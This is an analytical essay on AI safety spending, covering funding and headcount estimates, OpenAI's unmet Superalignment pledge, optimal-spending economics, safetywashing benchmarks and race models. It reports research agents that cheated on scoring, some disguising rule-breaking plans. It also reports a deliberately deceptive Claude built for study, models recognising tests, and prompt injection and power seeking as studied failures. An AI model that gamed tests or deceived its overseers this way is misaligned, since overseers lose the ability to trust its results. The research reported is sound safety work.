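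Public money is scarcer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, created the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers. OpenAI added $7.5 million in February 2026, which brought the fund to more than £27 million ($34 million), according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Most grants are between £50,000 and £1 million. The whole fund would cover the cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre for about a day and a half. It does not include the institute's own staff and research, so it understates British public spending on safety.

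The best public evidence of how much developers spend on safety is a count of their safety staff. Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, made the count for a column by Parmy Olson, which Mint republished as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. That is at most 3.4%, even though Glass.ai used a broad definition that included fellows on temporary contracts and people who report bugs for a reward. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the figures too low but declined to give their own. Anthropic said Glass.ai's count of 119 safety staff at the company missed many people because safety work is spread across its teams.

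Counts of full-time technical safety researchers are about 15 for OpenAI, 30 for Google DeepMind and 620 worldwide in 2025. They leave out people who spend only part of their time on safety.

These numbers can change quickly. In November 2026, Amodei set out new safety measures at Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. If Glass.ai's count was right in March, these transfers alone would more than double it.

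### Safety spending as a share of capability spending

Safety spending in 2025 can reasonably be compared with R&D spending at the five frontier developers with the most compute. OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on R&D. Anthropic spent about $3.7 billion on R&D compute, if R&D's share of its compute spending stayed the same as in the first half of the year. The two companies had 48% of the five developers' computing capacity at the end of 2025, so if the others' R&D spending was proportional to their capacity, the total was about $48 billion. The true figure is probably higher, because the Anthropic estimate leaves out salaries.

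The numerator, safety spending, takes more guesswork. The estimate for the narrow definition assumes that each of the 620 researchers costs $250,000 to $1 million a year, including compute. The estimate for the middle definition adds 100 to 300 developer employees, at $1 million to $2 million each, to the $550 million from donors. For the broad definition, the low estimate adds all 373 people, at $1 million each, to the donations. The high estimate assumes that the true headcount is three times as large, about 10% of staff, and that each of these people uses as much of the R&D budget as their colleagues do. The ratios are calculated after subtracting developers' safety spending from the $48 billion.

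| Definition | Safety spending in 2025 | Ratio to capability spending |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | $0.16–0.62 billion | 0.3–1.3% |
| Middle | $0.65–1.15 billion | 1.4–2.4% |
| Broad | $0.9–5.4 billion | 2–12% |

Developers therefore spent between $8 and $300 on capability for every dollar anyone spent on safety, or about $40 to $75 under the middle definition. Donations may more than triple in 2026, but Anthropic's quarterly compute bill grew almost fivefold in a year, so the ratio may not have improved.

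Published ratios vary even more, because people divide different things.

| What is divided | Result |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants by four hyperscalers' capex | 0.03% |
| Safety papers by all AI papers | 2% |
| Safety staff by all staff at four developers | at most 3.4% |
| Safety compute by total compute in Gan's model | 5% |

The first result is about a hundredth of the third, though both cover roughly the same period. The capex figure is the $113 billion from the third quarter of 2025, annualized. Safety looks tiny next to capex because capex also pays for ordinary cloud storage and recommender systems. Headcounts overstate safety's share if capability researchers use more compute per person than safety researchers.

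Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* describes the Georgetown University research that produced the 2% figure. The researchers defined safety broadly and found that it made up 5% of American papers from 2017 to 2021 and 1% of Chinese ones. Papers have since become a worse guide to what companies do, because developers still publish safety results but keep most of their capability research secret. Gan's 5% is the starting point of a model, not a measurement.

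Some popular ratios compare actual spending with what someone thinks it should be. Impatient_Longtermist's *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (2025) derives its thousandfold shortfall from an economic model of ideal spending. Gan cites a more modest target from Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that at least a third of AI R&D budgets should go to safety and ethical use. For the five developers, a third would have been about $16 billion in 2025, three times the highest estimate in the table.

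### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In 2023 OpenAI created a "Superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI promised this work 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Press accounts often shorten this to 20% of OpenAI's compute, which would be a far larger promise. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, so 20% of what it had at the end of 2023 was about 1.25% of what it had two years later.

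That growth implies that OpenAI had about 109,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. Renting the promised fifth of them at $2 an hour would still cost about $380 million a year, nearly as much as Coefficient Giving spent on all of AI safety in 2025. OpenAI could have provided less without breaking its promise, though, because "over four years" could mean a fifth of the chips for the whole period or a smaller amount of computing spread across it.

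OpenAI never gave the team the resources it had promised, according to Lazzaro (2024), citing earlier reporting by Fortune. The company dissolved the team within a year, and both leaders left. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) cites a former researcher who said that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the safety of future, more general systems had also left by August 2024. Outsiders can hold a company to such a promise only if the company reports how much compute each kind of work receives.

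A developer that wanted to keep one would have to take the chips from customers or from capability research. In Gan's model, taking them from customers doesn't change when new models arrive. Taking them from capability research gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better models. With Gan's starting assumptions, taking chips from capability research reduces the risk of catastrophe more for the same loss of service to customers if that research uses more than about 64% of the developer's compute.

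Gan applies this to accounts in which at least 73% of compute spending goes to something other than serving paying customers, the same share that Anthropic's prospectus implies. That share includes free access to Claude. Excluding it leaves at least 66%, some of which pays for Anthropic's own staff to use Claude, so the company could be on either side of the threshold.

### Why more money may not buy more research

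If donors' $1.8 billion for 2026 went entirely to the 620 technical researchers, each would receive about $2.9 million. In practice, much of it pays for policy work, training and new organisations, but the figure shows how fast funding has grown relative to the number of researchers. New researchers need years to learn to choose problems well, so if funding grows faster than the number of experienced people, some of the increase will go into higher salaries or weaker projects.

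Choosing grants also takes skilled people. The field has roughly 30 to 60 grantmakers, and three of them handled Coefficient Giving's $140 million of technical grants. One team at Coefficient Giving tripled its staff within a year and roughly tripled its grantmaking, and its members thought each dollar did about as much good as before. They were judging their own work, but their experience suggests that the field could use more money if it had more people to distribute it.

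Developers already employ many of the people needed for safety work. The first employees Anthropic transferred came mainly from its reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams, and the later group includes senior technical leaders. These people can probably help with security and monitoring right away, though they may need longer to become good at research on controlling future models. Donors who want to hire such people must compete with salaries of $500,000 to $1 million for senior researchers. A developer can reassign them within weeks, so safety work at these companies is limited by how much other work managers choose to give up.

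Funders can spend large sums on compute without adding people. At $2 per chip per hour, $1 billion would rent about 57,000 chips for a year, enough for outside researchers to run experiments that no university can afford. But some safety research requires access to the inner workings of a frontier model, which only its developer can grant.

Other proposals would put billions into films, advertising, lobbying and election campaigns, because people in those industries already know how to spend such sums. Supporters argue that technical advances help only if the law requires developers to use them. They may be right. The AI industry spent $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the CAIS Action Fund, one of the main safety advocacy groups, spent $310,000. But campaigning is not safety work under any of the three definitions, so a sharp rise in donations could leave the amount of research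 almost unchanged.

### Donations from Anthropic shareholders

The next large source of money may be Anthropic's own shares. Its co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. At a valuation of $1.3 trillion, roughly where the shares settled after their first days of trading, that is $10.4 billion for every 1% of the company they hold. Anthropic has also contributed stock to a public benefit fund, which Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes as a 5% contribution. If that means 5% of the whole company, the fund's stock is worth about $65 billion.

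Much less than this will reach safety research in the next few years. Insiders usually cannot sell until several months after a listing, and donors may prefer other causes, such as global health. Foundations also spend slowly. The OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion for 2026 is less than 1% of its stake in OpenAI of about $130 billion. At the same rate, a $65 billion fund would give away $500 million a year across all causes. Even so, a third of that would exceed what Coefficient Giving's technical team spent in 2025.

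Money from this source is also unstable. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic's valuation reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading and then fell to about $1.3 trillion. That fall cut the value of every pledged share by about 35%. If investors lost confidence in AI, safety organisations' budgets would shrink along with developers' budgets. An organisation that depends on Anthropic shareholders might also hesitate to recommend a slowdown that would lower the share price.

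### How much society should spend

The best-known attempt to work out the right amount is by the Stanford economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He imagines a typical American who can either consume income or spend part of it on lowering a one-time risk that AI kills everyone. At the best level of spending,

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

- s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk.
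- η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%.
- δ is the risk itself.
- V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption.

US agencies value a life at about $10 million, or 180 years of average consumption. With a risk of 1% and a cautious η of 0.01, society should spend about 1.8% of GDP a year (0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018).

In the full model, η depends on how much society has already spent. Jones assumes that the danger is ten years away, that money can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and that spending one year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable part. He gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

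| Change to the assumptions | Best share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is avoidable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the avoidable risk | 7.2% |
| Some weight on one future generation | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges. On average, the best share of GDP to spend was 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs but zero in 33%, usually because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

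Growiec and Prettner (2025) similarly find in *The Economics of p(doom)* that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to remove the danger from AI, even using risk estimates at the low end of expert opinion. But they assume that this payment would remove the danger completely, so they estimate how much safety would be worth without showing whether spending could achieve it.

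The main weakness of Jones's model is that nobody has measured how much risk a dollar removes. He had to assume a figure, and that figure determines whether the optimal spending is large or zero. His baseline also fails a simple cost-benefit check. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person at today's GDP, but the resulting 0.33 percentage point reduction in risk is worth only $33,000 to someone whose life is valued at $10 million. The model seems to include the benefits of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. If it included all ten years of costs, the optimal spending in the baseline would be zero, and spending would be worthwhile only if a year's GDP could remove more than about 80% of the avoidable risk.

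That correction undermines the case for spending trillions, but it has little bearing on whether today's budgets are too small, because the first few billion dollars can go to the most promising work. At $10 million a life, $1 billion is worth spending if it saves 100 Americans on average, which would require lowering the risk of extinction by about 3 in 10 million.

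## What capability spending does to safety research

Safety research depends partly on capability spending, which pays for the models that researchers study and for AI systems that can now do some of the research. This spending also pushes up salaries, which universities and non-profits struggle to match, and it can bring new models into use before anyone has good tests for them.

### Models to study

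Researchers can study some dangerous behaviour only in models capable of it. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes an early attempt in 2023 by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, to build a version of Claude that would appear to help its users while secretly trying to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to know whether standard training would remove the deception. If it did, the result would be hard to interpret. The training might work only on clumsy deception, so a more capable model allows a harder test.

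Developers decide who may run such tests. Outsiders can usually send questions to a finished model, but they cannot retrain it or examine earlier versions. Experiments can also be hard to repeat. Wang, Han and colleagues, who tested up to 22 models for *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), warn that researchers cannot always determine which version of a model a company's service is running. Outsiders who need special access also have a reason to stay on good terms with the company they are studying.

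### Safety that customers pay for

Some safety methods also improve products. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the first model is trained to give answers like those. Safety researchers helped develop the method to make AI systems do what people want. It also helped turn text predictors into chatbots that people would pay for, so companies had a commercial reason to improve it.

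That overlap also speeds up capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes the objection that "alignment", the effort to make AI follow human intentions, has become "business alignment", which mainly teaches models to write the code and summaries that customers want. The paper gives a similar account of scalable oversight, which began as research into supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. Researchers increasingly use the term for checking each step of a model's reasoning to improve its mathematics.

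Whether such a method reduces risk overall depends on what it fixes. If it fixes only the faults that put customers off, the developer sells more and can build a stronger model sooner, but the dangers customers never noticed remain.

Anthropic says in its prospectus that it expects the market to reward safe AI, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that the company also calls the returns on safety work unclear. Both can be true, because the incentive to do safety work depends on who is harmed when a model fails.

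| Failure | Who suffers most | Commercial reason to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| The model invents facts | The customer | Strong |
| An agent obeys instructions hidden in a web page | The customer and anyone whose data it handles | Strong |
| The model flatters its users | The user, who may enjoy it | Weak, or even a reason not to |
| The model helps someone plan an attack | Strangers | Mostly lawsuits, regulation and bad publicity |
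| The model escapes human control | Potentially everyone | Covers only the company's own losses |

A company may bear only a small part of the damage its model causes. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, for an expected harm of $10 billion. If the company is worth $1.3 trillion, its shareholders can lose no more than that, so their expected loss is at most $1.3 billion. Spending $3 billion to remove the risk would be well worth it for society but a bad investment for the shareholders.

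Insurance could narrow this gap by making risky developers pay higher premiums, but it may not be available for the largest risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Anthropic's warning that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole industry, may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

### AI systems that do safety research

More capable models could ease the shortage of safety researchers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the job of correcting faults in small open models. They studied ten failures:

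- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's false belief;
- jailbreaks, in which a user disguises a harmful request;
- prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing;
- power seeking;
- deception;
- hallucination;
- social bias;
- privacy violations;
- reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success;
- concealing uncertainty.

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research and the other agents' results, propose a training method, and train the target model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks, using the share of the gap to a perfect score that the method had closed:

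share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If a model improved from 40% to 85%, for example, the method closed 75% of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. They also barred the agents from training a model on a stronger model's answers.

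Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For every failure, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten failures. All had written a paper on at least one of the ten, and each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human proposals closed 20%.

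That last contrast exaggerates the difference, because it compares the best method from each automated run with the average human proposal. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method for deception did 20% better than the best human one, which would mean the best human idea closed roughly two-thirds of the gap.

Neither Anthropic nor Chen and colleagues treat the experiment as a direct comparison. The human researchers submitted an idea once and could not improve it after seeing the results. The agents tried about 150 methods per failure and kept the best, so some of their score is due to luck. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at frontier developers might have produced stronger ideas with more time, resources and incentive.

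Agents still cost much less than human researchers. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, excluding the chips that train the target model, compared with $1,200 for one person working eight hours. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose the tests, let agents search for promising methods, and then refine what the agents find.

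The researchers also tried the approach on a model close to commercial release. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Within 60 hours it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet was optimising its score on the same kind of audit that produced these figures. That audit covered only the ten failures, while Anthropic's full training has to deal with many others.

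Chen and colleagues also found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, but some agents disguised plans that broke the rules. None of these attempts became a reported result, although Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

The larger limitation is that this works only when a good test already exists, and nobody has one for whether a plan to control a much more capable future system is sound. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a 2026 paper, warns that automated research on such questions could look convincing while containing errors that both people and AI systems miss. A developer would then release a dangerous model believing it was safe.

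The same agents speed up capability research, where success is often easier to measure. Some safety failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so experiments on them take much longer than half an hour. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability. More capable models could greatly increase the amount of safety research and still leave it further behind capability research.

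### Competition for people

People still chose the failures and the benchmarks in this study, and people who can do that well are scarce. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier study of automated research, that they have far more exciting research directions than researchers to pursue them.

Universities and non-profits recruit from the same small group of researchers as the developers. A £50,000 grant, at the lower end of what the UK's Alignment Project usually gives, would pay a senior researcher earning $500,000 a year for about seven weeks. Developers can also offer shares, more compute and access to unreleased models.

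A researcher who joins a developer and keeps working on safety may achieve more there, but outsiders lose someone who can criticise the company freely, publish without its approval and train students. A manager under commercial pressure may also move the researcher to capability work, where the same skills are useful. High pay should eventually attract more people to AI research, but many of them will choose to work on capabilities.

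### What safety tests measure

Money spent on capability can also make safety research look more successful than it is. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability improvements as safety improvements. To find out how easily this could happen, they tested 26 chat models on capability and safety benchmarks.

They first combined 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, into one score for each model:

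capability score = Σ wⱼ × zⱼ

Here zⱼ is the model's result on benchmark j, rescaled so that all benchmarks have the same average and spread. Ren and colleagues set the weights wⱼ using principal component analysis, a statistical method, so that the single score captures as much of the variation between models as possible, which was about 71%. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. Ren and colleagues repeated the comparison with training compute for the 21 models where they could estimate it.

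| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on scalable oversight) | 89% | 92% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% | 83% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% | 80% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% | 34% |
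| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting disguised harmful requests | −31% | −15% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% | −91% |

The tests in the first four rows correlate with capability at least as strongly as ordinary capability benchmarks correlate with one another, which is 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks had this problem. A developer could raise its scores on them by training a larger model, without doing any safety work. The larger model would probably do worse on sycophancy and dangerous knowledge.

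The choice of formula can decide the result. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better. For a model that always states the same confidence,

Brier score = (confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

A model that is 60% confident in each answer and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24. A model that is 80% confident and right 90% of the time is less well calibrated but has a better (lower) score of 0.10, because it answers more questions correctly. Across the language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration alone had a 20.1% correlation.

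A safety property can be important even if it correlates highly with capability. For example, users benefit if larger models repeat fewer misconceptions. But Ren and colleagues argue that safety researchers should spend their limited time on problems that scale will not solve. They also accept that a low correlation does not prove a benchmark is good.

The exact percentages are less certain than the general pattern. The cutoff for a "low" correlation was 40%, but with only 26 models, a measured correlation of 40% could reflect a true value anywhere from about zero to 70%. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and relationships between capability and safety may have changed since.

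Wang and colleagues found that a correlation in a small sample of models disappeared in a larger one. Among their first seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless actions by AI agents seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64 between the two safety scores. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. They also found that on one benchmark that asks models to judge whether an agent's actions were unsafe, always answering "unsafe" earned a better official score than five of the 21 models tested.

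Later work supports the broader concern about what safety benchmarks measure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks intended to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, was more closely related to reasoning benchmarks than to other bias benchmarks, yet BBQ is often the only bias result developers report for new commercial models.

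Ren and colleagues' results suggest why. When a BBQ passage doesn't contain the answer, a biased model may rely on a stereotype, and scores on these questions had a correlation of −37% with capability. Questions whose passage contains the answer mostly test reading, and their scores had a correlation of 77% with capability.

Money meant for safety research can also go to capability work that is mislabelled as safety work. Ren and colleagues note that researchers have an incentive to mislabel their work this way when they apply for grants, and that incentive grows as donors give more. A donor can reduce the problem by asking how much a method improves safety when the underlying model stays the same.

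Even a good benchmark may come too late. According to CBS News, Anthropic acknowledges that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. It also says in its prospectus that models may recognise when they are being tested, which limits its ability to assess their safety. More money for tests would help, but researchers cannot fully check a test of a new behaviour until they have a model that shows it.

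### Should a safety-minded company build frontier models?

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company that would put safety first, and they argued that it had to build advanced models to do so. Supporters of this strategy mainly argue that safety researchers need the best models and that a leading company can influence its rivals and governments in ways an outside critic cannot.

The experiment on the early version of Opus 4.8 is concrete evidence for the research access argument, because outsiders could not have run it without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic also pays for safety research on a scale that few donors can match. It said in September 2026 that safety work had used about 6% of its research compute during a sample week in July. If that share applied to the $5.93 billion or more that it spent on training, research and internal use in the first half of the year, safety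 work received about $350 million of compute. By comparison, Coefficient Giving's technical safety team gave away $140 million in all of 2025.

But the same 6% means that for every dollar of research compute Anthropic spent on safety, it spent nearly $16 on other purposes. Much safety research also doesn't need to study a frontier model. Chen and colleagues ran their main experiments on open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters, although they used a frontier model to do the research. Nor do safety researchers need to own a frontier model, since other developers could give them access to theirs.

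The evidence for influence is weaker. After Dario Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him, according to Dagens PS. But agreeing in public is easy, and Anthropic itself warns in its prospectus that other companies may not adopt similar safety measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

Critics reply that a safety-minded developer behaves much like any other once it has to compete. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's appeal, partly in response to the success of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The company said the appeal mainly concerned future models able to fully automate AI research. Still, Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of the company's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. Anthropic would therefore lose a great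 deal by releasing models less often. It also acknowledges that its safety measures could slow its capability gains compared with less cautious competitors.

Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety and resigned that September, saying that AI companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. According to The State of AI, he thinks the company's safety work is sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving ahead. His case suggests that a reputation for safety can draw researchers who are worried about AI into a company that is advancing its capabilities.

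These facts show that Anthropic takes part in the race, but not how much it speeds the race up, because nobody can observe what the industry would have been like without it. Without Anthropic, rivals would probably have rented many of the same chips and hired many of the same people, so its budget overstates what it adds to total capability research. But its success also gives rivals a reason to spend more and release models sooner.

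The case for research access is therefore better supported than the case for influence. Influence would be easier to see if rivals copied a safety measure that was costly and brought in no sales. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not slow down alone but will let outside evaluators work inside the company. If rivals give evaluators equally deep access without being legally required to, the evidence for influence will be much stronger.

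## Competition for the lead and the choice of safety effort

A developer that spends longer on safety than its rivals may lose the lead, even if all of them would be better off if everyone were careful. Game theorists model such situations by asking what each player would do, given what the others do. Extra capital makes developers more careful in some of these models and less careful in others, depending mostly on who receives it.

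### A race with one winner

In the best-known model, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values the possible outcomes as follows:

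- 1 if its own AI works;
- 1 − e if a rival's AI works;
- 0 if there is a disaster.

Here e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. For a company, e is roughly how much it would lose by coming second.

Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.5, its only rival has 1.2, e is 0.5, and both know these values. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, its score is 0.7. The rival can beat that with a safety level just below 0.5, which is worth about 0.5 to it. Letting the leader win is worth only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to the rival, so it cuts its safety level.

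The leader has to respond by cutting its own safety to 0.6, where the rival has nothing to gain from winning. The rival could then win only with a safety level below 0.3, which would make winning worth less than 0.3 to it, while letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The leader therefore wins, with a 40% chance of disaster. Both teams would have preferred an agreement to be completely safe, because the leader would still have won and the outcome would have been worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to the rival, instead of 0.6 and 0.3.

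If Δ is the gap in capability, the rival holds back as long as s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e). The leader's safety is therefore

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

This formula shows what capital can change. In the table, an investment raises a team's capability by 0.2.

| Who receives the money | Capabilities | Gap | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.5 and 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |
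| The leader | 1.7 and 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0% |
| The rival | 1.5 and 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Both | 1.7 and 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |

Investment makes the leader safer if it widens the lead and less safe if it helps the rival catch up. The last row assumes that both teams gain the same amount of capability, but equal funding can produce unequal gains. Suppose the leader has $10 billion for compute, the rival has $5 billion, and investors give each another $10 billion. The leader's advantage in compute spending shrinks from 2:1 to 4:3. If capability rises with the logarithm of compute, the capability gap falls by 58%, and the leader's safety drops from 0.6 to 0.25. An investment boom that funds both teams equally could therefore make the leader less careful.

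Capital can also raise e, because a company that has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars may lose more by coming second than a company with few fixed costs. If e rose from 0.5 to 1 in the example, the leader's safety would fall from 0.6 to 0.3.

### More teams, more hostility, more information

Armstrong and his co-authors also calculated the average risk before anyone knows which team will be strongest. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and μ. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners. The table applies their formulas with μ = 1.

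| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

When nobody knows any team's capability, each of n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety level, s, by a small amount, x, its chance of winning rises by x/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where e is the level of enmity. But the cut also makes the AI more dangerous if the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by x/n. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en), so safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises.

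Adding teams usually raises the risk, but when μ is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers it from 3.0% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

This race is always more dangerous when teams have some information about capabilities than when they have none, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a reason to cut corners. Other models give different results. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites a study by Emery-Xu and co-authors in which revealing capabilities usually lowers the risk, except in a fierce race that a team can almost certainly win by cutting corners. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), rivals can see a company's internal models only after a delay. A longer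 delay lets a company build a larger lead before its rivals can respond, which makes an agreement to go slowly harder to sustain. The case for keeping capabilities secret is therefore weak, especially if developers are trying to agree on a slower pace.

### Buying safety and performance together

The teams in the race above cannot buy capability. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, each developer buys compute and divides it between performance, p, and safety, s:

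p = B × (compute for performance)^β

s = A × (compute for safety)^α × p^(−θ)

- s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one.
- α and β set how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute.
- θ sets how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.
- A and B set how productive the compute is.

In Jensen and colleagues' model, a developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, and a disaster hurts everyone. They found that, with identical developers, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β. For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5, so α/β is 1. A developer with a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster buys four times as much compute and splits it between safety and performance in the same proportion as before, which doubles its performance. Its chance of avoiding a disaster falls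 to 86% if θ is 1.5 and rises to 93% if θ is 0.5.

Chips deliver more computing per dollar every year, so it matters which case is closer to reality. Nobody has a good estimate of θ. Jensen and colleagues cite some benchmarks on which safety improves with compute, but these do not show how hard it will be to make much more capable systems safe.

In the model, giving money to the most careful developer can make a disaster more or less likely. A large enough subsidy to one developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because that developer can be careful and still win easily. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely. Jensen and colleagues call a developer "safety-conscious" if it thinks safety is expensive to achieve. They also found that subsidising a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals usually helps, but that subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious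 often does harm.

Given that finding, the case for investing in Anthropic because of its concern about safety depends on Anthropic being much more careful than OpenAI or Google DeepMind. But the result that a big subsidy makes the race safe assumes that the prize is fixed in size. If better performance also brings in more money, even a developer with no serious rivals has a reason to spend on performance.

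### When cheaper safety fails to lower risk

Trager and co-authors built a model in which a breakthrough that makes safety easier to achieve may not reduce the danger. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains why. Suppose a developer accepts a 10% risk of disaster to reach a certain level of performance, and a new method then halves the risk at every level. The developer could keep the same performance with a 5% risk. If it is competing for the lead, it may instead increase performance until the risk is back at 10%. Economists call this risk compensation.

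In this model, competition can cancel the whole safety gain. In rare cases, it can even increase total risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers the assumptions behind that result unlikely to hold in practice.

Making safety easier to achieve lowers the risk when developers cannot easily improve performance any further. A reckless developer is already building the strongest model it can, so it cannot use a safer method to build a stronger one. Small safety improvements may therefore help more when developers are reckless than when they are fairly careful.

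Reinforcement learning from human feedback may be a real case of risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that by making models more reliable, the technique may have made some developers comfortable releasing more capable ones. One reader replied that this effect can only occur if developers are holding back because of safety, which they did not seem to be doing. That objection is weaker now, because developers started delaying models over safety in 2026.

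### Contracts as a commitment to compete

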